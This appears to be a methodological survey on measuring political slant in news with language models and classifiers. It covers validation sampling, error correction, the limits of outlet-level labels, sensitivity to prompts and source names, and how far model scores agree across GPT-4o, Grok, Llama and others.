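A validation needs both a typical sample of articles and a balanced one. If 5 per cent of a website's articles are strongly partisan, a random sample of 250 will contain only about 12 or 13 of them, too few to show how well the model scores them.

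Researchers should then report errors and their direction separately for left, centre and right articles. An overall figure can hide a political imbalance, as the labels for rhetorical features in the television study show. The assistants and GPT-4o marked whether each of the 250 segments reinforced either party's viewpoints. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o marked about 11 per cent fewer segments than the assistants did as reinforcing Republican viewpoints, and about 27 per cent fewer as reinforcing Democratic viewpoints.

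The sample is small, so the imbalance may be partly due to chance. If it holds for the whole collection, it could exaggerate one of the study's main findings, that Fox News reinforces Republican viewpoints much more often than MSNBC reinforces Democratic ones. By contrast, Bermejo and colleagues found no sign of political bias in their models' mistakes, though they call that analysis preliminary.

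Once researchers know how large the errors are, they can correct later estimates for them. Even random errors sometimes need correcting, because they make articles look more varied than they are. Suppose two experts' average ratings have a variance of 1.0 across articles, and the differences between their ratings have a variance of 0.8. If their errors are independent and equally large, each expert's errors have a variance of 0.4, and the error in their average has a variance of 0.2. The true scores therefore have a variance of 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Braghieri and colleagues used this kind of correction when they estimated how much slant varies within and between outlets. They also used the experts' ratings instead of the model's scores, to avoid adding the model's errors to the experts'.

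Systematic errors can be corrected with a sample of articles that people have also scored. Let *m* be the model's score for an article, *h* the human score, *p* the probability that the article was chosen for human scoring, and *N* the total number of articles. The corrected average is:

corrected average = (sum of *m* over all articles + sum of (*h* − *m*) / *p* over the human-scored articles) / *N*

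Dividing by *p* gives more weight to articles that were less likely to be chosen, so the method also works with a balanced sample.

For example, a model might give 10,000 articles an average score of +0.30, slightly to the right. People then score a random 200 of them, and their scores are 0.20 lower than the model's on average, so the corrected average is +0.10. If the differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.11 to +0.31, so the articles may not lean right on average.

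Dutta and colleagues applied a version of this method, called *design-based supervised learning*, to their regression on rhetorical features. The estimated effect of reinforcing Republican viewpoints rose from 17.1 to 21.4 points, and its standard error rose from 0.16 to 2.8. The small effect of inflammatory language changed from +1.2 to −3.5 and was no longer statistically significant. The corrected estimates are much less precise because they depend on 250 human-scored segments. They also keep any bias the three assistants share, because the method estimates the result those assistants would have got by scoring the whole collection.

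The same study's figures for each station show why the correction matters. The estimated share of Fox News segments that reinforced Republican viewpoints is 69.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 69.7 to 69.9. The interval is so narrow because it accounts only for the number of segments, about 800,000, and not for labelling errors, which could easily move the figure by several percentage points.

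## Can an outlet's rating stand in for the score of an article?

An outlet's rating is a fair guess at which side a partisan article favours. It is a poor substitute for scoring the article itself, because many outlets publish a lot of articles near the centre and some that favour the other side. Researchers still use outlet ratings as reference labels for articles, both to train classifiers and to test language models.

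### Why researchers use outlet labels

Researchers use publishers' ratings to label articles mainly because this costs less than having people read and label each one. Yeh and colleagues gave publisher labels to more than 100,000 Dutch articles but collected readers' labels for fewer than 800. They knew some publisher labels would be wrong, but they assumed that partisan publishers run more partisan articles than other publishers do, so the labels would carry more information than noise. Computer scientists call this approach *distant supervision*.

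Outlet labels are also easy to reproduce, since two teams using the same ratings will always give an article the same label. The labels come from outside the research team, which is partly why Wang and colleagues preferred them to their own researchers' labels.

A classifier can learn from faulty labels if the errors are random, because they partly cancel over thousands of examples. The errors in outlet labels aren't random, because all of an outlet's articles share a label and often a style. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) describe a 2019 competition to detect articles with an extreme left or right stance. The organisers supplied 754,000 articles with outlet labels and 1,273 that people had labelled individually. All the top systems did best when their developers trained them on the small set alone, even though the outlet-labelled set was hundreds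 of times larger. The small set probably had an advantage because it also supplied test articles.

### Learning the outlet instead of the stance

If every Breitbart article in a dataset has the label "right", a classifier can get them all correct by learning to recognise Breitbart, possibly from bylines, stock phrases and house style alone.

Baly and colleagues tested for this shortcut with 34,737 articles from 73 outlets. The articles and their labels of left, centre or right came from AllSides, a company that rates news outlets. The researchers removed the names of authors and outlets, then fine-tuned two versions of BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained one version on data that included other articles from the 12 outlets in the test set, and the other on data with no articles from those outlets. They tested both versions on the same 1,200 articles.

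| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest label | 42% |
| BERT, trained on the test outlets and others | 80% |
| BERT, trained only on other outlets | 37% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 46% |
| The same, with triplet training | 51% |
| Triplet training plus information about the outlet's Twitter followers | 72% |

On unfamiliar outlets, BERT did worse than a program that gave every article the same label. In a separate test, it picked the right publisher from the 73 outlets 80 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had removed the names.

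They tried two ways to block the shortcut. In *adversarial training*, one part of the network predicts the article's stance while another tries to identify its outlet, and both work from the same internal representation of the text. Training adjusts that representation to minimise:

error in predicting stance − λ × error in predicting outlet

Because of the minus sign, training favours representations from which the outlet is hard to identify, and λ sets how strongly. The best results came with λ = 0.7.

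*Triplet training* compares three articles on the same topic. The second has the same label as the first but a different publisher, and the third has the same publisher as the first but a different label. If *D* is the distance between two articles' representations and ε is a small margin, the penalty is:

max(*D*(first, second) − *D*(first, third) + ε, 0)

Training pulls together articles with the same stance and pushes apart articles from the same outlet with different stances. But two articles from one outlet can have different labels only if at least one departs from the outlet's usual label. Articles that depart from it were rare in the dataset, so the 35,017 triplets must have reused a small number of them many times.

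Both methods improved accuracy, but it was still far below 80 per cent. The estimates are rough because the test covered only 12 outlets and the researchers trained each model once. Errors caused by a single outlet's style could lower a model's accuracy by up to 8 percentage points.

Adding the profile descriptions of each outlet's Twitter followers produced the largest further gain. These descriptions are the same for every article from an outlet, so on their own they can't separate a left-leaning article from a right-leaning one by the same outlet. They can help a model guess the outlet's rating, which nearly always matches the article's label in this dataset.

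*Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) instead trains its classifier on 182,538 news links that Republican or Democratic politicians shared on Twitter, each labelled with the sharer's party. Articles from the same outlet can therefore have different labels. This matters because the study follows journalists who change employers, and a classifier that relied on house style could mistake a new employer's style for a change in the journalist's stance. The classifier may still rely on house style, though less, if politicians mostly share articles from friendly outlets.

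### A 97 per cent match and 70 per cent variation

In the dataset from Baly and colleagues, only 1,080 articles, or 3.11 per cent, had a label different from their outlet's. Later researchers have used this figure to defend outlet labels. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025), for example, cites it when calling the inaccuracy of such labels acceptable.

Braghieri and colleagues appear to contradict it. After correcting their experts' ratings for random error, they found that differences between outlets account for only 30 per cent of the variance in articles' stance scores. The other 70 per cent comes from differences between articles from the same outlet.

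The difference in scales explains only part of the conflict. On the three-way scale, an outlet whose articles all score between −3 and −1 would match the label "left" every time, despite the variation. But suppose half of all articles come from left-leaning outlets and score −1, −2 or −3, while the other half come from right-leaning outlets and score +1, +2 or +3. Every article would match its outlet's side, and outlets would account for at least 75 per cent of the variance, however the scores fell within those ranges. A share as low as 30 per cent suggests that many articles are neutral or on the opposite side from their outlet.

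Braghieri and colleagues used a model to score articles on a scale five points long. The average Fox News article scored 0.88 points to the right of the average *New York Times* article, but at least half of each outlet's articles were neutral or leaned the opposite way from the outlet's average.

The choice of articles also matters. AllSides picks articles on prominent political stories to show how different sides cover them. Baly and colleagues reproduce one set, on the end of coronavirus lockdowns, that has two practical guides to the risks of going out and a column arguing that the lockdown should end. Braghieri and colleagues drew most of their articles at random from a year's political and public-affairs coverage, which includes many routine reports. Their model scored 43 per cent of opinion pieces at least 2 in either direction, but only 2 per cent of other articles. A collection with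 more opinion pieces will therefore contain more articles that clearly take a side.

The most important difference is probably where the labels came from. Baly and colleagues say theirs are judgements of individual articles, made through blind surveys, editorial reviews and community feedback. But Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, Right, and Center*, say AllSides uses much the same methods to rate whole outlets. Wang and colleagues, who collected a newer set of articles from AllSides, say each article inherits its publisher's rating.

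If AllSides assigned most of the older labels in the same way, the 97 per cent figure shows only that it rarely departed from its own outlet ratings, not that people who read the articles without knowing the publisher would choose the same labels. The experts in the study by Braghieri and colleagues did not know the publisher of the articles they read, so their ratings are much better evidence about individual articles. Researchers still use the older dataset as a reference, for example in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the risks of using language models to label text.

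Using outlet averages can change a study's conclusions. Braghieri and colleagues compared the average stance scores of articles that registered Republicans and Democrats clicked on through Facebook. The gap was 0.16 of the scale's length with article scores but only 0.10 when they gave each article its outlet's average. Outlet averages don't capture that Republicans and Democrats often choose different articles from the same outlet. Among people who went directly to an outlet's homepage, this within-outlet difference was close to zero, so outlet averages would have given nearly the same gap as article scores.

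### Do readers agree with the outlet label?

Ganguly and colleagues tested whether articles follow their outlet's leaning. Crowd workers labelled 460 articles on gun policy and immigration as liberal, neutral or conservative. Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023) report in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* that more than half of the labels differed from the outlet's. Poor labelling could account for some of the mismatches, since labels chosen at random from the three would differ from the outlet's about two-thirds of the time.

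Park and colleagues used trained coders instead and concluded that outlet labels were "decent proxies" for political leaning. The coders did not know the source of each article, and they agreed closely (alpha of 0.91). But the sample favoured outlet labels. Half of it came from outlets rated as unreliable, which may be more uniformly partisan than ordinary newspapers. The researchers also excluded 104 of the 907 political articles because the coders found them neutral, and a neutral article can't match an outlet label of left or right.

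Neutral articles are common even at outlets with a clear leaning. *In Plain Sight*, the study of biased passages, also had a person label each article's overall stance. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) reports that each publisher in that dataset produced many articles labeled centrist.

Solaiman found a similar pattern in BiasLab, where two crowd workers judged each of 300 articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

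| Crowd workers' combined label | Articles |
|---|---|
| Same side as the outlet | 144 |
| Centre | 72 |
| Opposite side from the outlet | 54 |
| None, because one chose left and the other right | 30 |

Fewer than half of the articles got the outlet's label. Of the 198 with a partisan label, 54 (27 per cent) were on the opposite side from the outlet. Some of these 54 labels are probably mistakes, because the workers mainly judged short extracts and some partisan labels reflect only one worker's view, the other having chosen "centre". The 72 centre labels are harder to dismiss as mistakes, because both workers had to choose centre.

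### What a low match rate can mean

When a language model disagrees with an outlet label, either could be wrong. Suppose a dataset has 100 articles and the outlet's label gives the true stance of only 60. The table compares three imaginary scorers. The third picks the right label 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are split equally between the two wrong labels.

| Scorer | Matches the outlet label | Gets the true stance |
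|---|---|---|
| Reads every article perfectly | 60 | 100 |
| Recognises the outlet and repeats its rating | 100 | 60 |
| Reads articles well but makes mistakes | 52 | 80 |

Ranking scorers by how often they match the outlet label puts the one that ignores each article's argument first. A model that improves at reading articles could even match the label less often, if the older version relied more on recognising outlets.

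In BiasLab, GPT-4o matched the outlet label for 59 per cent of articles, compared with 48 per cent for the crowd workers. This doesn't show that GPT-4o read the articles better, because every "centre" answer counted as a miss and the workers chose "centre" more often. The dataset also had 202 articles from right-leaning outlets, so a program that always answered "right" would have matched 67 per cent of the labels.

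Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on full articles from Baly and colleagues' dataset. With a short prompt defining left, centre and right, the model matched 62 per cent of the labels. Adding a list of well-known outlets grouped by leaning raised this to 68 per cent. The researchers never gave the model an article's source, but it may have inferred the source from the style or from names in the text. They warned that the list could lead the model to look for keywords instead of analysing the article. Another prompt combined a list of outlets with a long list of political indicators and matched only 59 per cent, so listing outlets doesn't always help.

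GPT-4o matched only 41 to 45 per cent of the labels on newer items containing a summary or opening paragraph. Random guessing would match about 33 per cent, because AllSides had grouped the items in threes, with one each from the left, centre and right. The researchers attribute the drop from 62 per cent to the missing context, although the articles were also different.

The labels may explain some of the mismatches, since an opening paragraph can be neutral even if the rest of the article isn't. But on 60 of these items, the two trained researchers read the same short text and matched the publisher's label 90 and 82 per cent of the time, while the GPT labels shown to crowd workers matched only about half the time. This suggests that the model also made mistakes. The team chose the 60 items by hand, so these rates may not hold for the full collection. The two researchers may also have found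 the task easier if they knew how the team had built the set.

When a model's score for an article disagrees with the outlet's label, either could be wrong. To find out which, researchers need people to score a sample of these articles without seeing the publisher or the model's score. If the people mostly agree with the model, the outlet labels are the main problem.

### Can language models rate whole outlets?

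Outlet labels make more sense for judging ratings of whole outlets. Hernandes and Corsi gave a November 2023 version of GPT-4, without internet access, the web addresses of 5,877 news sources and asked it to rate them on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, but this excludes the roughly two-thirds of sources to which GPT-4 gave no rating.

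It declined to rate less popular sites more often, and its ratings of those sites were less accurate. It also tended not to rate sources that Media Bias/Fact Check considered centrist, which made its ratings as a whole look more polarised. Among sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had placed on the left or far left, the correlation was only 0.12. Correlations usually fall when the range is narrow, but one this low is still a reason not to use the ratings to decide which of two left-wing sites is more extreme.

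In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) gave several models only an outlet's name. The best model, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, matched the left, centre or right label from Media Bias/Fact Check 87 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 matched it 64 per cent of the time, and always choosing the most common label would have matched it 43 per cent of the time. In their wider tests, models did better on popular and American outlets.

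A model that sees only an outlet's name or web address can't judge its content, so it must rely on what it learned in training, which could include the published ratings themselves or wider discussion of the outlet. Two results suggest that the models weren't simply repeating memorised ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. GPT-4 placed *The Economist* on the centre-right, whereas the site puts it in the centre. When asked about an outlet's factual reliability, which the site also rates, Llama 3 did no better than always choosing the most common label. Outlets' political reputations are probably discussed more widely than their accuracy, which may explain the Llama 3 result.

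Newer systems for rating outlets use more evidence. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) combines articles, Wikipedia entries and networks of connections between outlets. It also introduces a benchmark of 2,600 outlets with five-point labels. Those labels also come from Media Bias/Fact Check, so a high score on the benchmark would still mean agreement with one organisation's judgement.

Researchers can avoid depending on an outlet's reputation by scoring its articles and averaging the results, as Haider and colleagues do. But removing the outlet's name may not stop a model from using its reputation, because BERT could usually identify the publisher without the name, and newer models may do so more easily. A stronger test would use outlets that launched or changed their political line after the model's training data ends. The training data would then contain no reputation for the outlet,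 or an outdated one, so the scores would have to come from the articles.

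## When do automated scores go wrong, and why?

Many scoring errors occur because the scorer relies on a clue that usually goes with a stance, such as an insult, a party's name or a subject like climate change, but is misleading in the article being scored. These clues work well on openly partisan articles, so a scorer that depends on them can do well on a balanced test set and still incorrectly score a neutral report that quotes one politician at length. Scores for the same text can also change when someone rewords the prompt, switches to another model or leaves the author's party visible to the scorer.

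### Quotations, loaded words and grim news

*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* gives an unusually detailed account of what models misread in headlines and Facebook posts about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from October 2023 to January 2024. The three researchers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65 to 0.68, but GPT-5's kappa with their final labels was only 0.34 on 2,961 texts.

The comparison puts GPT-5 at a disadvantage, because the researchers worked from written guidelines while the model's prompt only named the seven categories. In a smaller test, adding guidelines to the prompt made no clear difference. Kappa was 0.09 without them, 0.08 with definitions, and 0.07 with definitions and examples. But that test is weak evidence either way, because most of its texts were unbiased or unclear and GPT-5 labelled a different number of texts with each prompt.

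The example errors come from RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on their labels. It labelled a headline as biased that only reported Benjamin Netanyahu's statement that Israel would return to fighting. It labelled "There are terrorists in my house" as biased against Palestine, apparently because of the word "terrorists". It labelled a headline asking whether a ground offensive in Gaza was doomed to failure as biased against Israel, although the headline questioned a military plan, not the country.

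Mistaking quoted speech for the writer's opinion could do more damage than the other errors, because newspapers quote whoever is in power. If a scorer regularly made this mistake, a newspaper that reported the president's statements every day would seem to move right under a Republican and left under a Democrat, even if its own position stayed the same.

The human standard for quotations is not entirely consistent, though. The researchers' guidelines treat attribution to a source as a sign of neutrality, yet one of their examples of bias against Palestine is a post that consists almost entirely of a singer's quoted attack on Palestinians. Another is a headline that calls the Hamas attack "terrorist" without context. Choosing whom to quote is an editorial decision, so it is reasonable to count some quotations towards an article's stance. But a model can't apply that distinction unless someone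 writes it down. A workable rule might be to count quoted speech only when the writer endorses it or leaves out the other side's reply.

Negative tone causes a similar problem. The same guidelines include a sentence reporting that, according to Gaza's health ministry, the death toll there had passed 25,000, and they class it as unbiased. The sentence reports terrible news without taking a side. A scorer that looks for negative words near the name of a country or party could easily mistake it for a biased one.

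Names can also change how a model judges tone. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models classified the tone of identical phrases differently when researchers swapped the political target. Replacing politicians' names with invented ones reduced the effect. In stance scoring, the invented names would need party labels, as in "Senator Smith, a Democrat," because the scorer still has to know which party each person belongs to.

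GPT-5 handled texts with several actors better than RoBERTa did, and its typical mistake was to label subtly biased texts "unbiased". Larger models may therefore make fewer crude errors but miss more slant. Misses matter more when they are more common on one side, as they were for a version of RoBERTa that worked from guidelines without fine-tuning. It missed the bias in more than half of the texts biased against Palestine, compared with 42 per cent of those biased against Israel. An outlet that published equal numbers of each would therefore appear to lean against Israel.

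### Subjects that models link to a party

Wang, Haider and colleagues asked GPT to explain its lean labels for the Media Bias Detector. They found that it associated climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, regardless of the article's argument. The detector's definition of lean includes a party's "concerns", so it allows this, but judging lean by topic is an error if the score is meant to show what the writer argues for.

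The link between topic and party can vary, however. In the television study, which also used GPT-4o, Dutta and colleagues found that crime was one of the least partisan topics on every station. Their prompt asked about language, framing and viewpoints, and didn't mention parties' concerns. Television transcripts also differ from newspaper articles, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference in results, but a narrower definition is easy to try.

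Associations of this kind are useful in other tasks. In *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023), GPT-4 had to identify the party of people who posted political tweets. One of its explanations was that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to emphasise their religious beliefs in public. This is sensible evidence about an unknown author's party, but it would be a bad reason to score a news report about a church as further right.

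Scorers can assign a political side even to articles with no political content. GPT-4o, for example, placed a volleyball story on the Republican side. Letting the scorer decline may not be enough to prevent this. The seven categories in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* included "not applicable", but the RoBERTa version without fine-tuning still assigned a direction to some posts unrelated to the conflict. Filtering out non-political articles before scoring is probably safer, although the filter will also make mistakes on stories such as athletes protesting during the national anthem.

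Wang, Haider and colleagues recommend that researchers who cannot remove these associations compare articles about the same event. They also warn that the associations may shift over time. A model trained before the parties swapped positions on an issue would still score articles by the old positions.

### Slant that one article doesn't show

Even a model that interprets text perfectly can miss slant if it is given only one article. The invented inflation report left out rising wages and employment. A model could detect the omission only if it already had the missing figures, which is possible for last year's news but not for statistics published this morning.

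Wang and colleagues report that seeing how other outlets covered the same event helped their two trained researchers decide whether an item was slanted or just normal reporting. Researchers could likewise give a model several reports of an event and ask which facts each one omits. The answer would depend on which outlets were included, and the comparison would not reveal any fact that all of them left out.

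Bias in the choice of stories is even harder to detect. A newspaper could report one burglary by an immigrant every day and ignore burglaries by anyone else, yet each report could be accurate and even-handed and deserve a score of 0. The pattern appears only when someone counts the stories and compares them with police statistics or with other newspapers' coverage.

An article with false balance treats a well-supported claim and a baseless one as equals. A neutral stance score may still be correct, because the article may favour neither party. Detecting false balance requires judging the evidence for each claim, which is a separate task from judging which side the article supports.

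### Scoring the same article again

Repeating an identical prompt usually gives a similar answer, as Haider and colleagues found with the detector's prompt. In a larger test for *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked three open-weight models to rate the political position and credibility of 47 American and German news outlets, repeating every prompt ten times with the randomness setting at zero. On average, 98 per cent of Mixtral's answers to a prompt matched its most common answer, compared with 95 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 87 per cent for GPT-OSS.

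Human coders are rarely as consistent as repeated runs of one model. In 2023, *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* reported that GPT-4's repeated answers agreed with each other much more closely than different people's answers did. But repeated runs share the same tendencies and mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among people with different reading habits.

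Small changes of wording also seem to matter little, at least for outlets. When Wenzel Neves and colleagues asked the models for their "opinion" of an outlet instead of asking them to "rate" it, consistency barely changed and accuracy did not change significantly. Switching between English and German had limited effects. But GPT-4o's agreement with AllSides labels changed when Wang and colleagues added lists of outlets or political positions to the prompt. The information in a prompt probably matters more than its phrasing.

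Asking for a longer explanation might also change the label. Wang and colleagues had GPT label their 60 items once with a one-sentence explanation and once with a three-point explanation. The label changed for 8 items (13 per cent), including one that went from "right" with the shorter explanation to "centre" with the longer one. The researchers suggest that the longer reasoning may have led the model to a different conclusion.

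That is plausible, but the labels came from separate runs, and some might have changed even with the same prompt. Researchers would need to run each version several times, say five, to find out. If an item came out "right" in all five brief runs and "centre" in all five detailed ones, the request for detail would be the likely cause. If both versions produced a mixture of the two labels, the item would be close to the border between them.

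Whether a one-point change in score alters an article's category depends on where the category boundaries fall. The Media Bias Detector's dashboard groups −1, 0 and +1 as "Neutral", so a change from −1 to −2 moves an article into another category, while a change from −4 to −5 does not. Using fewer categories hides score changes within each category, so the remaining instability appears at the boundaries. For an article near a boundary, it is better to report the original score or the share of runs that put it on each side.

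Switching models changes the labels much more than rerunning the same model. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), four models labelled 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. Each model labelled every statement ten times. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least consistent, with an average alpha of 0.78 across its own runs. The alpha between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, using each model's most common label for each statement, was only 0.55.

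The change was partly an improvement, since agreement with human coders rose from 0.43 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.55 for GPT-4o. The two models are also a generation apart, and a minor update might change far fewer labels. But even a better model can distort comparisons over time. If a website switches to a model that scores articles 0.3 points further left, every newspaper will appear to move left on the same day. The usual safeguard is to score a sample of old articles with both models, measure the difference, and rescore the whole archive if the difference is large.

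A researcher who tests twenty combinations of prompt and model on the same 250 articles and reports the best score will overstate that combination's accuracy, because the score is partly due to luck. The final test needs articles that were not used to choose the combination.

### The same words under another name

Vallejo Vera and Driggers chose the Austrian statements to repeat a 2018 experiment by the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer, who gave ten human coders the same statements, sometimes with a party's name inserted at random. A coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", or the same sentence beginning "We Greens". In the published version of *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), the models labelled each statement without a party name and under the names of four parties.

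The table shows the average chance of each label across the four models, calculated from the coefficients of the published regression.

| Party name in the statement | Positive about immigration | Negative about immigration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 33% |
| Greens (left) | 56% | 22% |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 49% | 27% |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 40% | 35% |
| Freedom Party (far right) | 26% | 50% |

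Replacing "Greens" with "Freedom Party" more than halved the chance of a positive label. The human coders also reacted to these two parties, but not to the two nearer the centre. Telling the models to ignore party names did not remove the effect.

These averages include many statements that are too clear for a name to matter. The effect on a typical, fairly neutral statement was much larger. Vallejo Vera and Driggers estimate that the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label for such a statement by 46 percentage points, from about 14 to 60 per cent, compared with 22 points for the human coders. Names clearly affected the models' labels at least as much as the coders', but the effect may not be quite twice as large. The models' labels contained less random variation, and this kind of regression gives larger estimates when there is less such variation.

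This may not all be error. One statement proposed assessing each year how many immigrants the country needs and with what qualifications. Without a party name, the models labelled it neutral. People labelled it negative, perhaps because they knew how Austrian politicians use such language. A party's name gives the models some of that context. But if researchers want to find out whether the Greens write more positively about immigration than the Freedom Party, they will partly assume the answer by using labels that depend on the parties' reputations.

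A name can also have the opposite effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on political and social topics, and varied the information about the author in the prompt. Without this information, average agreement was above 90 per cent, whichever model had written the statements.

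Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. For DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, the average fall was 6.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. On international relations the falls were larger:

| Model | Change in agreement when the author was "a person from China" |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not statistically significant) |
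| o3-mini | −2.6 |

In one case DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when the author was described as "a person" and at 0 per cent when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The conflict between the stated author and the text lowered the rating, whereas in Austria the name had made the statement look more like the author's presumed opinion.

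A model could disagree with a statement and still classify its stance correctly, and neither experiment used news articles. But the experiments do show that a name can influence a model more than the words that follow it, which is a good reason to remove outlet names before scoring. Researchers could easily test this effect on news by taking wire stories that many outlets publish word for word, adding "Fox News" to some copies and "MSNBC" to others, and comparing the scores.

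If outlet names pull scores toward the outlets' reputations, ordinary validation might not reveal it. Suppose a model's score is 80 per cent the accurate score for the text and 20 per cent the outlet's reputation. A neutral article, which should score 0, would score +0.8 if its outlet had a reputation of +4. Differences between outlets would look too large and differences within each outlet too small. Yet the scores would match published outlet ratings better than accurate scores would.

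### Does the model's own politics matter?

Wang, Haider and colleagues point out that GPT models tend to give left-leaning answers when researchers test their political views. This lean doesn't necessarily bias their scores, just as a left-wing historian can still identify a conservative editorial. But it could if it shifts a model's midpoint to the left, so that the model scores a mildly liberal article as neutral and a neutral one as conservative.

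In the study of political tweets, GPT-4 was about as likely as the human experts to favour one party, and crowd workers were significantly more biased than either. This is mildly reassuring, but the experts may themselves have been biased, and identifying a politician's party is easier than judging whether a news report is neutral.

Evidence of a tilt is stronger for judgements about reliability. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the text of 2,302 news sites' homepages and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. Among sites NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models called right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

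Political bias is one explanation for the models' harsher ratings of right-leaning outlets. Another is that the right-leaning sites in the "reliable" group may have passed NewsGuard's test by a smaller margin, which would make them harder for any judge to rate. The models' labels for the sites' political orientation agreed well with NewsGuard's, so a model can apparently rate right-leaning outlets more harshly and still label them as right-leaning.

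For 27 American outlets, Wenzel Neves and colleagues calculated the rank correlation of models' ratings with expert ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and with survey answers from Democrats, independents and Republicans.

| Ratings compared | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right position: three models | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
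| Left-right position: experts | | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Credibility: three models | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.14 | −0.24 to −0.01 |
| Credibility: experts | | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models' ratings of outlets' left-right position matched Democrats' ratings slightly better than Republicans'. With 27 outlets, the gap is too small to mean much, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.70 runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.85. Democrats and Republicans disagreed far more about which outlets to trust, and the models' trust ratings were clearly closer to Democrats'.

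The experts showed the same pattern in both cases. The researchers therefore suggest that the models may look left-leaning because they resemble expert opinion, not because they have a political preference. If Media Bias/Fact Check's expert ratings are accurate, the models are right to resemble them and Republicans' ratings are less accurate, but if the expert ratings lean left, the models have probably inherited that lean. GPT-OSS and Llama both mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check in some of their explanations, so the site evidently appeared in their training data.

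German respondents disagreed much less about where outlets stand. The models' ratings of 20 German outlets correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with those of every political camp in the survey, including people who reject the mainstream media. When all camps rank the outlets in nearly the same order, a model that reproduces that order doesn't favor any one camp.

A more direct test would use mirrored articles. Researchers could take an article, exchange the parties and their policies throughout, and score both versions. On a scale centred on 0, an even-handed scorer should give opposite scores, such as −3 and +3. If *s* is the original article's score and *s*′ is the mirrored one's, then:

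tilt = (*s* + *s*′) / 2

Scores of −3 and +2 for the two versions would give a tilt of −0.5, meaning that the model placed both half a point too far left. Some articles have no believable mirror image. For example, a Democratic politician campaigning to ban abortion would be news in itself. The method would work best on stories about polls, fundraising and scandals, where either party could plausibly take either role.

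### Five models and two stations

To check whether their findings depended on GPT-4o's politics, Dutta and colleagues repeated the scoring with four other models that had different political reputations. Earlier studies had described Grok as conservative, Gemini as fairly centrist and Llama 4 as similar to Grok, while DeepSeek didn't fit neatly on the American political scale. All the models used the same prompt to score the 250 segments that the research assistants had rated, and then the 10,000 episodes that GPT-4o had already scored.

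| Model | Fit with human scores (R²) | Scores compared with GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 to 0.84 | More extreme on both sides |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 to 0.84 | Closer to the centre |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.75 | Slightly further left |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.75 | Somewhat closer to the centre |

The main findings held across all five models. Each put Fox News further from neutral than MSNBC, and each showed MSNBC and CNN moving left after the 2016 election and back toward the centre after the 2020 one. The political leaning of any single company's model can't easily explain that agreement.

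The models' political reputations did not reliably predict how their scores would differ. Llama and Grok both have a reputation for being conservative. Llama's scores placed most news further left, as might be expected of a conservative model, but Grok's were mainly more extreme in both directions. A model's answers to a political questionnaire therefore can't simply be converted into a correction for its scores.

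Models can put articles in nearly the same order and still place the centre differently, because ranking doesn't require a standard for neutrality. A model can rank two segments just by detecting that one criticises Democrats more than the other. It does need a standard to score a segment as neutral, and the prompt defined 50 only as "Neutral / non-partisan". The rest of that standard had to come from each model's training.

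Correlation does not detect this disagreement, because it stays the same when every score shifts by a constant amount. Suppose one model's scores for a station's segments are normally distributed, with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. About 31 per cent of the segments fall below 40, the cutoff Dutta and colleagues use to class a score as liberal. If a second model scores every segment five points lower, the mean is 40 and half of the segments fall below the cutoff. Both models would rank the segments identically, but the station would look much more liberal under the second.

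The comparison between Fox and MSNBC can depend heavily on which score is treated as neutral. For 2017 to 2020, GPT-4o's approach gave Fox an average score of 74.9 and MSNBC 34.3, which put Fox 24.9 points from the midpoint of 50 and MSNBC 15.7. If truly neutral coverage scored 54.6 instead, the two stations would be equally far from neutral. For 2013 to 2016, when Fox averaged 68.6 and MSNBC 46.1, neutral coverage would have to score just over 57 for the distances to be equal.

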